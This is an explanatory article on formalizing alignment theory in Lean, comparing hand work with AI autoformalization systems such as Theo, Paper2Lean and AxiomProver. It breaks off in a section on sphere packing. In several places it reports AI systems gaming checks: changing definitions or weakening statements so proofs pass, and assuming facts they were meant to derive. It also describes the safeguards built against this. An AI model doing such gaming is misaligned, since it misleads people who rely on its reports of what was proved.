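# Formalizing alignment theory by hand now or waiting for autoformalization

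## What formalizing a theory involves

Alignment theory is mathematical work on how to make AI systems safe, and nearly all of it exists only as ordinary prose and formulas. People could translate it by hand into a language in which a computer can check every step, or they could leave the translation to AI systems. According to the AI company Anthropic, its models translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days in 2026, a job that mathematicians had expected to take years.

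A formalized theory contains several kinds of material, and machines handle some of them better than others, so whether it is wise to wait depends on which part of the theory is being translated.

### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language. Formalization means writing definitions, statements and proofs in such a language, and autoformalization means having an AI system do this from ordinary mathematical text. Proof assistants include HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, which is used for the Fermat proof.

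Lean's users rarely write a proof out in full. They call tactics, short commands such as "simplify this" or "split into cases", and each tactic generates a stretch of completely explicit proof. The kernel, a small part of the program, then checks this proof and accepts or rejects it. Lean's official manual notes that, because of this design, a faulty tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted. Kernels can be very small. The one in HOL Light has a few hundred lines of code, as Hales, Adams and colleagues note in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), and specialists have examined it closely.

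A half-finished proof is still useful in Lean, thanks to a placeholder named sorry. Anyone who writes it where a proof should go can carry on with the rest of the file, and Lean gives a warning. The Mathlib Manual, under *Control flow*, puts sorry among the commands that should not appear in a final proof. A sorry buried deep in some earlier lemma is easy to miss by eye, but Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends, and a hidden sorry turns up in that list. (The list also exposed a spurious short proof of Fermat's theorem, described in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which exploited a bug outside the kernel that Lean's developers have since fixed.)

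Most people start from Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics formalized in Lean, rather than from bare axioms. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* list 107,386 definitions, 220,675 theorems and 588 contributors. Someone who needs a fact about finite sums or continuous functions can usually look it up in Mathlib and cite it by name.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The kernel checks only the first. A reader must still judge whether the formal statement is faithful, that is, whether it means what the informal one was meant to mean.

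### A small theorem to formalize

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in 2015 as a safer alternative to agents that always take the action with the highest expected utility. Such agents are dangerous when their utility functions leave something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

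A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 0.1, it samples from the best tenth of what a person might do.

The safety result concerns costs that the utility function fails to mention. Write p(a) for the base probability of action a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of taking it, and c(a) for its cost, which may be any function that is never negative. The theorem is that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost under the base distribution. It has a two-line proof:

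1. Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q for every action a, since a quantilizer either scales an action's base probability up by 1/q or gives it less than that.
2. Multiply by c(a) ≥ 0 and add up over all actions: Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ p(a)·c(a).

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, and one of them is a disaster that does 1 unit of harm while the rest do none. The base distribution then has an expected harm of 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses at random among the 100 best-ranked actions. If the disaster is among them, the quantilizer chooses it with probability 1/100, so the expected harm is 0.01, which is exactly the bound. A maximizer that ranked the disaster first would choose it every time, and the expected harm would be 1.

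The theorem covers only a single decision. If the harm depends on a sequence of choices, the factors multiply, so two independent decisions at q = 0.1 can raise the expected harm a hundredfold, and six can raise it a millionfold. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers do badly, and adds that much depends on the choice of base distribution.

### Four products

Here is the same material in Lean style, for a finite set A of actions, with the proofs still missing.

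```lean
variable {A : Type*} [Fintype A] {q : ℝ} {p u c : A → ℝ}

-- DEFINITION: the probability that a quantilizer takes action a
noncomputable def quantilizer (q : ℝ) (p u : A → ℝ) (a : A) : ℝ :=
  let above := ∑ b, if u a < u b then p b else 0
  let tied  := ∑ b, if u b = u a then p b else 0
  p a / q * min 1 (max 0 ((q - above) / tied))

-- INTERFACE LEMMA: no action gets more than 1/q times its base probability
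lemma quantilizer_le (hq : 0 < q) (hp : ∀ a, 0 ≤ p a) (a : A) :
    quantilizer q p u a ≤ p a / q := by sorry

-- INTERFACE LEMMA: the probabilities add up to 1
lemma quantilizer_sum (hq : 0 < q) (hq1 : q ≤ 1)
    (hp : ∀ a, 0 ≤ p a) (hp1 : ∑ a, p a = 1) :
    ∑ a, quantilizer q p u a = 1 := by sorry

-- STATEMENT: the cost bound
theorem quantilizer_cost (hq : 0 < q) (hp : ∀ a, 0 ≤ p a)
    (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a) :
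    ∑ a, quantilizer q p u a * c a ≤ 1 / q * ∑ a, p a * c a := by
  -- PROOF: goes here
  sorry
```

The notation `A → ℝ` stands for a function that assigns a real number to each action, `u` is the expected utility, and names such as `hq` label the assumptions.

The Lean definition is more exact than the English. "The top tenth" is unclear when an action straddles the cut-off, so a formalizer has to choose a rule that an informal explanation could leave out. Take three actions, ranked from best to worst, with base probabilities 0.06, 0.07 and 0.87. The top tenth contains all of the first action's probability and 0.04 of the second's, so the quantilizer takes them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and never takes the third. The last line of the definition does this arithmetic and also shares the remainder fairly among actions with equal utility.

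Defining a quantilizer takes a few lines, but for other theories the definitions can be most of the work. In 2018, Kevin Buzzard, Johan Commelin and Patrick Massot set out to define perfectoid spaces, a kind of object in arithmetic geometry, in Lean. It took eight months and around 16,000 lines, and Buzzard remarks in *What is the point of computers?* (2021) that the result could be summed up as a formalization of the single line "let X be a perfectoid space". It took so many lines because, as their paper *Formalising perfectoid spaces* (2019) explains, the definition rests on many intermediate definitions, which in turn needed theorems before they made sense.

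Interface lemmas (programmers would call them an API) are the basic facts about a definition that let other people use it without unfolding it. The first one in the file is line 1 of the informal proof. Once it is proved, people working on costs no longer need to deal with the awkward expression with `min` and `max`. Taylor also used the same inequality to show that no rule with the same cost guarantee achieves higher expected utility than a quantilizer. If the cost is 1 for one action, a, and 0 for all others, any rule that satisfies the guarantee must give a a probability of at most p(a)/q. A rule maximizes expected utility under these caps by giving each action as much probability as its cap allows, starting from the top of the ranking, which is what a quantilizer does.

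The theorem's proof never uses the second interface lemma, which states that a quantilizer's probabilities add up to 1. The lemma is included because a definition that failed it would be wrong even if the cost bound held. It is probably the hardest thing in the file to prove, since the argument has to go through the ranking level by level. Papers tend to leave such facts out. The perfectoid project is an example of a definition with few facts proved about it. Its three members constructed no example except the empty perfectoid space, and they knew that they lacked the prerequisites for any of the serious theorems.

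The statement comes next. It assumes that q is positive and that the base probabilities and costs are non-negative. It does not assume that the base probabilities add up to 1, because the proof does not need this. A reader who wants to know what the theorem guarantees must read the statement and every definition it mentions, but can skip the proof.

The proof would replace the final `sorry` with a few lines. One step would multiply the first lemma by the cost and sum over the actions, and another would move the constant 1/q outside the sum. Mathlib has the general facts for both. An ugly or roundabout proof would still establish the theorem, and the proof is the only one of the four products that a program can certify as complete.

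### What alignment theory contains

Quantilizers are a small part of a varied field. One branch, agent foundations, studies idealized reasoners and decision-makers. Its best-known result is probably MIRI's logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has settled them. For example, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a remote digit of π being 7. John Wentworth's work on natural latents is about when two agents with different internal models of the world must still form matching concepts. Vanessa Kosoy has developed a learning theory for agents rather than passive predictors. Another branch, the theory of scalable oversight, studies how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, and includes theorems about debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Some of this work is in papers with full proofs,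 and some is in posts on forums such as LessWrong, where a definition may change from one post to the next.

### The cost of doing it by hand

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the cannonball pyramid. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computer calculation. Twelve referees worked on it for years, then gave up, exhausted, without certifying the whole proof. Hales had by then lost patience with refereeing, and in January 2003 he announced a project to formalize the proof. The project finished in 2014 and produced about half a million lines of proof scripts. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), Hales estimates that it took 20 work-years.

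Another large project of the period went at a similar pace. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*, by Gonthier, Asperti and thirteen others, describes a six-year effort to machine-check a proof of a famous result about finite groups.

Formalizing a proof is slow because a proof assistant needs all the details that human readers can fill in for themselves. Proofs written for people also rely on centuries of published work, only a small part of which had been formalized. In the Kepler project, Hales and colleagues found that each new concept needed its own library of supporting lemmas, so they reorganized the proof around a small number of major concepts. The work was also tedious, because using a known theorem meant finding its name in order to cite it. Hales kept a record of about ten thousand such searches.

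Not all of the 20 work-years went into translation. Hales rewrote the mathematics as the project went along, in a book that served as the project's blueprint, a detailed plan that splits a proof into small linked steps for formalization. Each week he asked whether revising the proof or formalizing the existing one would advance the project more, and until shortly before the end he chose to revise. The team also corrected hundreds of small errors. A faster translator would therefore have saved only part of the time, as a good deal of the rest went into improving the proof.

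These figures are a poor guide to how much work formalizing alignment theory would take, because many of its proofs are short. An experienced Lean user would need at most an afternoon to formalize the quantilizer bound, including the interface lemmas. But the figures do explain why, before 2025, hardly anyone thought of formalizing a young theory whose definitions might change the next year.

### Three options

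The first option is for people to write all the definitions, interface lemmas, statements and proofs by hand, much as the Kepler team did. They end up understanding every line, but the proofs take about as much work as they did in earlier formalization projects.

The second option is to leave the theory in prose until an AI system can take in a paper and produce all four products. Recent experience supports waiting. The Next Web reported in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that Buzzard had a five-year grant of £1 million to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem when the eleven-day machine version appeared. But waiting delays any benefit of a formal version, and someone will still have to read the machine's definitions and statements to check that they are faithful to the theory.

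In the third option, people write the definitions and statements by hand and leave the proofs to an AI prover, a system that searches for proofs of statements that are already formal. Large human collaborations have long worked in roughly this way, and the arrangement doesn't require the prover to be a person. In the Kepler collaboration, the definitions and the statements of lemmas served as a specification, and Hales points out that any formal proof of a lemma moved the project forward, no matter who produced it or how.

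A funding proposal on Manifund, a website for small grants, applies the idea to alignment theory. Candidates include quantilizers and logical induction. For each result, the applicant, a mathematician, would write a short article containing only the definitions and statements, then a matching Lean file with `sorry` in place of every nontrivial proof. The file would include "sanity check" lemmas about the definitions, like `quantilizer_sum` above. AI systems would supply most of the proofs in a separate file. The Lean tool Comparator would then check that the second file proves exactly the statements in the first, using only permitted axioms. The applicant asks for at least $7,000, enough for two months.

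The applicant divides the work this way because there is a robust check for a machine's proofs but not for its statements. According to the proposal, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has occasionally changed a definition in a way that made the theorem easier to prove. The applicant also concedes that the strategy is useful when statements are short compared with proofs. The quantilizer bound is a marginal case by that standard, since its definition is longer than the proof of its main theorem.

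## How autoformalization systems work

The first successful systems, in 2024, only searched for proofs of theorems already stated in Lean. The systems of 2025 and 2026 start from a research paper and write the definitions and statements as well as the proofs, using a prover as one of several components.

### Provers trained on the kernel's verdict

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024 and published the details in *Nature* the following year. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) credits it as the first model to prove olympiad-level problems in Lean. A prover learns by attempting formal problems, and far too few existed, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language. It translated each one in many versions, which gave about 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but this hardly matters for training,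 because the prover can still practice on a mistranslated problem and Lean's kernel can still check whether a proof of it is valid.

AlphaProof is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and a reward makes the successful ones more likely next time. It proposes tactics, and a search modeled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, follows up the promising ones. AlphaProof gets a reward if the kernel accepts the finished proof. No person has to grade the proofs, so training can run over millions of problems, and the program can solve harder ones over time. For an especially hard problem, AlphaProof generated many variants and trained on those before coming back to the original.

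AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored one point short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a similar method for its first DeepSeek-Prover, also from 2024. It generated millions of formal statements from competition problems and threw out the useless ones, including any whose assumptions it could prove contradictory. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so proofs of those statements would teach the model nothing.

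DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) added a way of breaking up hard theorems. A large general model sketches a proof as a chain of intermediate claims, each with `sorry` in place of its proof, and a smaller prover then works on the claims one by one. For the quantilizer bound, the sketch could look like this:

```lean
theorem quantilizer_cost (hq : 0 < q) (hp : ∀ a, 0 ≤ p a)
    (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a) :
    ∑ a, quantilizer q p u a * c a ≤ 1 / q * ∑ a, p a * c a := by
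  have h1 : ∀ a, quantilizer q p u a * c a ≤ p a / q * c a := by sorry
  have h2 : ∑ a, quantilizer q p u a * c a ≤ ∑ a, p a / q * c a := by sorry
  have h3 : ∑ a, p a / q * c a = 1 / q * ∑ a, p a * c a := by sorry
  exact h2.trans_eq h3
```

The last line derives the theorem from the claims, so Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from them before they are proved. Once the small prover has proved the claims, DeepSeek combines the results into a full proof. It first trains the final model on such proofs and the large model's informal reasoning, then continues with reinforcement learning.

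Newer provers score much higher than these systems. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as solving 47 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, even with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. It lists the more recent AlephProver as solving 668, at an average cost of $68 a problem. AxiomProver, another newer system, solved eight of the 12 problems in the December 2025 Putnam by the end of the competition and the other four in the following days, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*.

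If the reward comes only from the kernel, a model that also writes the statement can earn it by proving a different, easier theorem. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades each attempt on a scale while training an open-weight model. An answer that Lean rejects gets 0.05, a complete proof of a wrong statement gets 0.30, a right statement whose proof still has holes gets 0.50, and a complete proof of the right statement gets 0.9 or more. On a set of research-level theorems, the share that the model formalized correctly within four attempts rose from 15.7% to 36.7%. A correct formalization is available for comparison during training, but not for a new paper.

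### Feedback from real projects

Competition problems are short and self-contained, whereas a missing proof in a real project may depend on definitions from several other files. Letson and colleagues collected 5,663 such gaps, each marked by a `sorry`, from the January 2026 versions of 78 public Lean projects, and tested provers on 1,000 of the most recent. Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialized prover trained on competition problems, filled 11.3% of them with 32 attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model, filled 7.8% at the first attempt and 15.4% with 32 independent attempts. When it was given Lean's error message after each failure, it filled 27.1% with 16 attempts.

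The best single system in the test filled 30.3% of the 1,000 gaps, and all the systems together filled 35.7%. Nobody knows how many of the gaps had a proof, and much stronger models have come out since. The finding about error messages has held up better, and later systems all work in a loop with Lean.

One of the gaps concerned a property that the project had defined itself. A version of Google's Gemini with a search tool kept searching Mathlib for a lemma that did not exist. The same model without the tool read the definition and built the proof from it. Formalizing alignment theory would constantly require proofs like this, because few of its concepts are in Mathlib.

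### Theo: from a paper to a formal statement

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues built Theo, a system that runs inside Claude Code. The user supplies a paper and a short prompt. An AI agent called the orchestrator hands tasks to other agents and decides what to do with their results. It writes no mathematics itself, so failed proofs and error messages do not fill up the memory it needs for planning.

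The first of these agents extracts the paper's main theorem and every definition and assumption it needs. A planner then lists the concepts missing from Mathlib, and Theo takes them one at a time, starting with those that others depend on. For each concept, an agent lists well-known properties it should have. Several other agents independently write a Lean definition and try to prove that it has those properties. An "auctioneer" picks the best candidate by the share of properties proved, the apparent faithfulness of the definition and the length of the code. If no candidate is good enough, the orchestrator requests more.

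Soltani Moakhar and colleagues compare these properties to unit tests. The lemma `quantilizer_sum` could serve as one. Such tests catch only errors that violate the chosen properties. A "quantilizer" that ignored utility and copied the base distribution would pass that test, and for any q up to 1 it would also satisfy the cost bound. To exclude it, somebody would have to think of another property, such as that the agent never takes an action from outside the top fraction.

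For this reason Theo also has a "faithfulness judge", which compares each formal statement with the original text. It first deletes all comments from the Lean code, because an AI wrote them and they could be misleading. Two of its four checks compare the code with the text directly. In the other two, an agent translates the code back into prose, and the judge compares this translation with the original. For instance, if a formalizer had added an assumption that no cost exceeds 1, that assumption should appear in the translation but not in the original. The checks use different models, since a model may be poor at spotting its own mistakes. Another agent then reviews every discrepancy, and a single confirmed error is enough to reject the statement.

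### Theo: from a statement to a proof

In Theo, one agent first writes the proof in prose, following the paper where it can, and a critic checks it for undefined terms, hidden cases and steps that do not follow. Other agents then split the argument into lemmas and state each one in Lean, with `sorry` in place of its proof.

Theo next proves the theorem from the lemmas before proving the lemmas themselves, because a lemma that looks reasonable may turn out to be too weak to help prove the theorem, and any work on proving it would be wasted. Theo then treats each lemma like the theorem, splitting it further if necessary, until the pieces are small enough to prove directly. After every attempt, a tool checks that the statement is byte-for-byte unchanged, so a prover cannot succeed by weakening it. When an attempt fails, the prover gives a reason, and the orchestrator may add a missing lemma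 or restate a faulty one.

The exception is published results that a paper only cites, which Theo may enter as axioms after the faithfulness judge has compared the Lean version with the cited result. A reader then has to trust both the published result and its Lean translation.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested Theo's prover on 32 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems, whose statements were already in Lean, and it proved all of them. They also ran a larger test on seven research papers, two by OpenAI and five from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Theo formalized and proved main theorems from each paper, and human experts checked the statements. The table shows what the work would have cost at list prices for metered use.

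| Subject of the theorem | Axioms added | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Solving several communication problems jointly | 0 | $1,697 |
| Choosing a location by taking medians | 0 | $1,240 |
| Fractional and integral covers | 1 | $688 |
| Recovering a sequence from traces with deletions | 2 | $2,609 |
| Learning mixtures of two Gaussians | 3 | $4,527 |
| Unit distances between points in the plane | 2 | $2,481 |
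| Cycle double covers of graphs | 3 | $438 |

In the two cases without axioms, Theo proved even the cited results from scratch. The axiom in the paper on covers differs from the others because it is an inequality from the paper itself. Theo could not prove it, and found a counterexample to an earlier lemma that the published proof relies on. The main theorem may well be true, but for now it depends on an inequality without a valid proof.

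Theo did not cover whole papers. The Gaussian paper is best known for an efficient learning algorithm, but the team formalized only the result that six moments (averages of powers of the data) determine the mixture. The team lists proofs about algorithms among Theo's limitations. In alignment theory, this limitation could matter most for work on debate, whose theorems concern what debaters and judges with limited computing power can do.

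### Paper2Lean and the dependency graph

*PAPER2LEAN* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Paper2Lean, a system designed to formalize entire papers, including minor lemmas and remarks. An agent reads the paper's PDF, lists every assumption, definition, algorithm and result, and records which depend on which. If the paper uses a construction without defining it, the agent adds an entry for the missing definition. It also attaches any assumption made at the start of a section to every result it affects.

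The result is a dependency graph, with arrows from each item to the items that use it. In the quantilizer file, an arrow would run from the definition to `quantilizer_le` and another from there to the cost bound. The system rejects circular dependencies, so it can sort the items into layers. Agents can work on all the items in a layer at once, but they don't start the next layer until the current layer's statements compile and Paper2Lean has frozen them.

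Agents working on many linked theorems need a shared graph. Without one, two agents might define the same concept in incompatible ways, or one might change a definition while another was proving something about it. The graph also reduces how much must be rechecked after a correction. If someone changed how quantilizers treat ties, the graph would show which lemmas needed rechecking. Prove2Me, another system for linked theorems, relies on a shared graph for the same reason.

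For each item, one agent writes the statement in Lean, a second compares it with the paper, and a third repairs it if necessary. This cycle repeats until the second agent accepts the statement. Planning and proving agents then replace the remaining `sorry` placeholders with proofs, and a "golfer" agent shortens the finished proofs. After a batch of papers, another agent looks for duplicates, such as two papers' separate definitions of the same concept, and merges them into a shared library.

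Paper2Lean does not allow new axioms. Instead, Bai and colleagues prepared the background theory in advance, mainly by having an earlier system formalize part of a textbook on convex analysis. This takes more work at the start than Theo's policy, but every later paper in the field can use the formalized theory.

They tested the system on 20 papers in mathematical optimization, each between 5 and 43 pages long. All 20 Lean projects compiled without any `sorry`. Four experts, two per paper, compared the 494 formal items with the papers and judged 473 faithful. The other 21 were spread over seven papers, the worst of which had six wrong items out of 24.

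One of the 21 was a remark that the path of a certain system converges in a strong sense if the setting has a property called Kadec–Klee. The Lean version left out the path. Its theorem assumed the Kadec–Klee property and concluded the same property, so the proof was just `id`, Lean's function that returns its input. The kernel correctly accepted it, and the checking agent had accepted it too.

Paper2Lean also has a weakness that Theo's byte-for-byte comparison avoids. After repeated failures, the proving agents may add assumptions to a statement if they conclude that some are missing. They are often right, because papers leave some assumptions unstated. But in one case that Bai and colleagues describe, the agents assumed key facts they were supposed to derive.

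### What the kernel checks

Theo and Paper2Lean divide the checking between Lean and human or AI reviewers in much the same way.

| Step | Mechanical check | Judgment by a model or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the content of the paper | References resolve and there are no circular dependencies | Whether the list is complete and accurate |
| Writing definitions | Lean accepts them, and the kernel checks proofs of their expected properties | Whether the properties are the right ones and the definition means what it should |
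| Writing statements | Lean accepts them | Whether they are faithful |
| Adding cited results as axioms | Lean lists every axiom used | Whether each axiom matches the source, and whether the source is right |
| Proving | The kernel checks every step | None needed |
| Keeping the statement fixed during proof | Text comparison or Comparator | Whether a permitted change is legitimate |
| Refactoring | The kernel checks the revised proofs | Whether the code is easier to read and reuse |

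Most of the computing goes into the proofs, which the kernel can check. When Bai and colleagues ran three of their papers through OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the model used about 112 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on the statements and about 400 million on the proofs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model, needed 3.4 times as many tokens for the proofs. Both models proved all 81 items in these papers, and each got 80 of the 81 statements right.

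### Asking the author

A paper's text sometimes allows several readings, so a model cannot always settle what it means by reading more carefully. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system for authors who want to formalize their own work. Like Paper2Lean, it begins by turning the paper into a dependency graph. Before the system writes any Lean, a reviewing agent checks whether each prose statement in the graph matches the paper, has only one sensible reading, and is true. The remaining stages plan which results to reuse from existing libraries, write the Lean statements, fill in the proofs, and link each piece of Lean code to the passage it formalizes.

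If the context resolves an ambiguity, the system records its interpretation as an assumption that the author can edit. Otherwise it stops and asks the author. It also lets the author decide on any repair that would substantially change a main result, since there are usually several ways to fix a false theorem and the smallest change may drop the part the author cares about.

The developers tested the system on their own paper about the effects of treatments in extreme events. Five of the paper's seven results were false as printed. One was a formula for the size of an effect, whose proof relied on an independence assumption that the paper never made. The reviewing agent constructed an example that met all the stated assumptions but for which the formula gave 3/2 instead of the correct 3/4. The system also recorded 94 interpretations that the paper left implicit. After the developers accepted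 weaker versions of the faulty results, the system proved all seven with no extra axioms. In another of their papers, 15 of 29 results needed revision.

A few statistics papers are too little evidence to expect the same error rate in alignment theory. But many alignment definitions come from forum posts by a small number of people, and such a system is most useful while those people are available and remember what they meant.

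### What a run costs

The seven papers in Theo's test would have cost $13,681 at metered prices. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues instead paid about $1,200 for six months of a $200 monthly subscription. The difference comes from how Anthropic prices its subscriptions, so it may not last.

The Vlasov–Maxwell–Landau project, which formalized a theorem about charged plasma, produced 10,445 lines of Lean in ten days. It used 229 human prompts and about $6,300 of computing, or about 60 cents a line. Theo's formalization of the result on cycle double covers ran to 5,713 lines and cost about 8 cents a line. Paper2Lean's token use varied even more, from 11 million for a nine-page paper to 275 million for a 30-page one.

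A single researcher with a small grant could afford these sums, but they leave out people's time, which is harder to reduce. A computer scientist with limited knowledge of Lean worked with Theo on the paper about covers, and Bai and colleagues needed four specialists who knew both optimization and Lean to find the 21 bad statements. Their fields have far more such people than alignment theory does.

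### Scores in late 2026

Proving theorems at the level of a graduate textbook is now close to a solved problem. On October 29, 2026, four systems were tied at 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), which has 100 private problems, mostly from textbooks and qualifying exams. One of the four systems, Claude Sonnet 5.5, took under six minutes and cost $0.56 per problem. However, Vals AI gave the systems the theorem statements already written in Lean. It had human experts write them because earlier benchmarks contained faulty statements, especially where models had written them.

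Theorems from recent research are harder to prove. According to Jana and colleagues, no model working alone has proved more than 20% of the 41 theorems in ArXivLean, which come from new papers. Systems that combine several models and work for longer can do much better.

The best place to see this is lean-eval, a public benchmark and leaderboard run by Lean. People write the statements, mostly with existing Mathlib definitions and at most a page or so of additional setup. The problems should be hard but usually have a known proof. Anyone can submit a solution, and it counts if Comparator accepts it. The score doesn't depend on whether the code is readable or reusable.

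The organizers hoped that most of the problems would be too hard for publicly available models at launch. In early June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover led Lean's leaderboard with 45 problems solved, including the existence of Nash equilibria in finite games. By late November, Axiom Prover led the leaderboard with 264, though the set of problems had also grown. Axiom Prover's solutions include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a famous geometry problem that mathematicians had settled only in 2025. It also proved that an algorithm can multiply two n-digit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n log n, which suggests that theorems about running time are now within reach of the strongest provers.

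In a few of the problems, the solver has to supply definitions as well as proofs. One requires constructing the Jacobian, a geometric object attached to a curve. The file leaves the definition blank and lists theorems it must satisfy. For any curve with a chosen point, these theorems determine the Jacobian up to isomorphism. Axiom Prover also solved this problem. The kernel can check a definition like this almost as strictly as a proof, but only because mathematicians have long agreed on which properties a Jacobian should have.

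## What happened when AI completed projects begun by hand

Mathematicians had begun formalizing several famous theorems in Lean by hand before AI systems could formalize whole papers. In analytic number theory and sphere packing, AI systems used the human projects' material to finish the formalizations. For Fermat's Last Theorem, an AI system completed a formalization by a different route while the human project was still under way. These cases are natural experiments on the value of early hand work, because people published both what they had built and what the AI system did with it. The evidence is imperfect, since the systems improved a great deal between cases and companies chose most of the theorems.

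### The prime number theorem

The prime number theorem states that there are roughly x/log x primes up to a large number x. People had already formalized it in older proof assistants, but the mathematicians Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao wanted a stronger version in Lean. They set this challenge in January 2024, according to Lichtman (2025) in *Gauss*. The project description in Ecosyste.ms' *PrimeNumberTheoremAnd* gives the aim as proving the theorem "with classical error term".

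This term limits how much a weighted count of the primes up to x can differ from x. In the classical bound, the relative error is at most a constant times exp(−c·√(log x)), for some positive c. By July 2025 the human team had proved a weaker bound, with (log x)^(1/10) in place of √(log x). For x = 10^100 and c = 1, the exponential is about 0.00000026 in the classical bound and about 0.18 in the team's.

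The gap between the two comes from the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control the error. The proof cuts off an infinite integral at some height T, which adds an error of about 1/T. It then shifts the rest of the integral into a region without zeros, which leaves an error of about x^(−w), where w is the region's width at height T. The region narrows as T grows, so a larger T shrinks the first error and increases the second. Ignoring constants, the human team had a region of width 1/(log T)^9, so the two errors balance when log T = (log x)/(log T)^9, or log T = (log x)^(1/10). The same calculation with a region of width 1/log T gives log T = (log x)^(1/2), which leads to the classical bound.

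The human project relied heavily on volunteers. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Kontorovich describes software engineers who took on individual goals when they had a few free hours on a weekend. Progress was slow but steady until a workshop, where participants spent five eight-hour days on the remaining goals and Kontorovich then completed the last step. So the 18 months up to July 2025 contained far less than 18 months of full-time work.

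Gauss, an autoformalization agent built by the start-up Math, Inc., then proved the classical version in about three weeks. Math, Inc. says the result has about 25,000 lines of Lean, with 1,100 theorems and definitions. In *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*, Poiroux (2025) told a forum of Lean users that Gauss wrote the files on complex analysis, the zeta function and the wider zero-free region. Math, Inc. adapted three other files, including the one with the final theorem, from the human project. It changed a few statements, mainly to put in the better exponent, and had Gauss repair the proofs.

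People also wrote a new blueprint for Gauss, with some informal proofs by language models. Whenever Gauss failed to prove something, it returned an analysis of the failure. Sometimes it had mistranslated the statement, sometimes the step was too big, and occasionally the informal claim was wrong. A mathematician then revised the blueprint, and one lemma about antiderivatives eventually needed a network of smaller lemmas. Adam Topaz, a mathematician on the forum, observed that most of the entries would be implicit steps in an ordinary proof. Gauss managed larger steps over time, but people still had to check the critical statements. They missed a few mistranslated lemmas, and Gauss used some of them later.

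Kontorovich called the result a great achievement, with many caveats. Jason Rute, a researcher in AI theorem proving, pointed out that the human project was partly a way for its members to learn Lean, and that earlier formalizers of the theorem had probably been quicker. Rute also counted only about 30 definitions in Gauss's code, all basic, and was not surprised that Math, Inc. had picked a theorem of this kind. When Rute asked Kevin Buzzard how he would feel if the company beat him to Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard said he would be elated, but he doubted that such systems could handle definitions well, especially in Mathlib's style.

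### Gaps between primes

In 2026 Axiom Math also used the library from Kontorovich and Tao's project, to formalize the theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. The proof uses a sieve that James Maynard devised and the online collaboration Polymath8b refined. A sieve is a way of estimating how many numbers remain when multiples of small primes are removed. Mathlib had the primes and some estimates for counting them but, as Morrison notes in *Bounded gaps between primes*, no sieve of this type. Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues describe in *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes* how they had AxiomProver build the missing theory on top of Mathlib and the Kontorovich–Tao library.

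In *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*, Chen, Hariharan and colleagues wrote the blueprint first. It is about 150 pages long, and two of its seven authors are members of the sphere-packing team. Their rules required each definition to introduce exactly one object, and each lemma to have one conclusion, as few assumptions as possible, and a list of every earlier entry it uses. Even the textbook fact that the Möbius function (a function with values −1, 0 and 1) sums to zero over the divisors of any number above 1 gets its own entry and proof.

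The formalization assumes one deep result, the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions, and proves everything else in Lean. People then reviewed AxiomProver's code and organized it into a library with the help of in-house tools.

### Sphere packing

The Lean community's *SpherePacking 1* traces the sphere-packing project to a lecture that Buzzard gave in Lausanne in November 2023. The audience included Maryna Viazovska, who had won a Fields Medal for finding the densest packing of equal balls in eight dimensions, and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate on exchange. In March 2024, the two launched a project to formalize Viazovska's proof, and several colleagues joined them.

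The best packing places the balls' centers on the E8 lattice. The lattice consists of the points whose eight coordinates are either all integers or all halves of odd integers, and add up to an even number. The balls fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about a quarter. To show that no packing does better, Viazovska used a theorem by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. It applies to suitable functions that are never positive beyond a certain distance from the origin and whose Fourier transforms are never negative. Dividing such a function's value at the origin by its transform's value there gives an upper limit on the density of every packing. Viazovska constructed a "magic" function for which this limit is exactly the density of the E8 packing.

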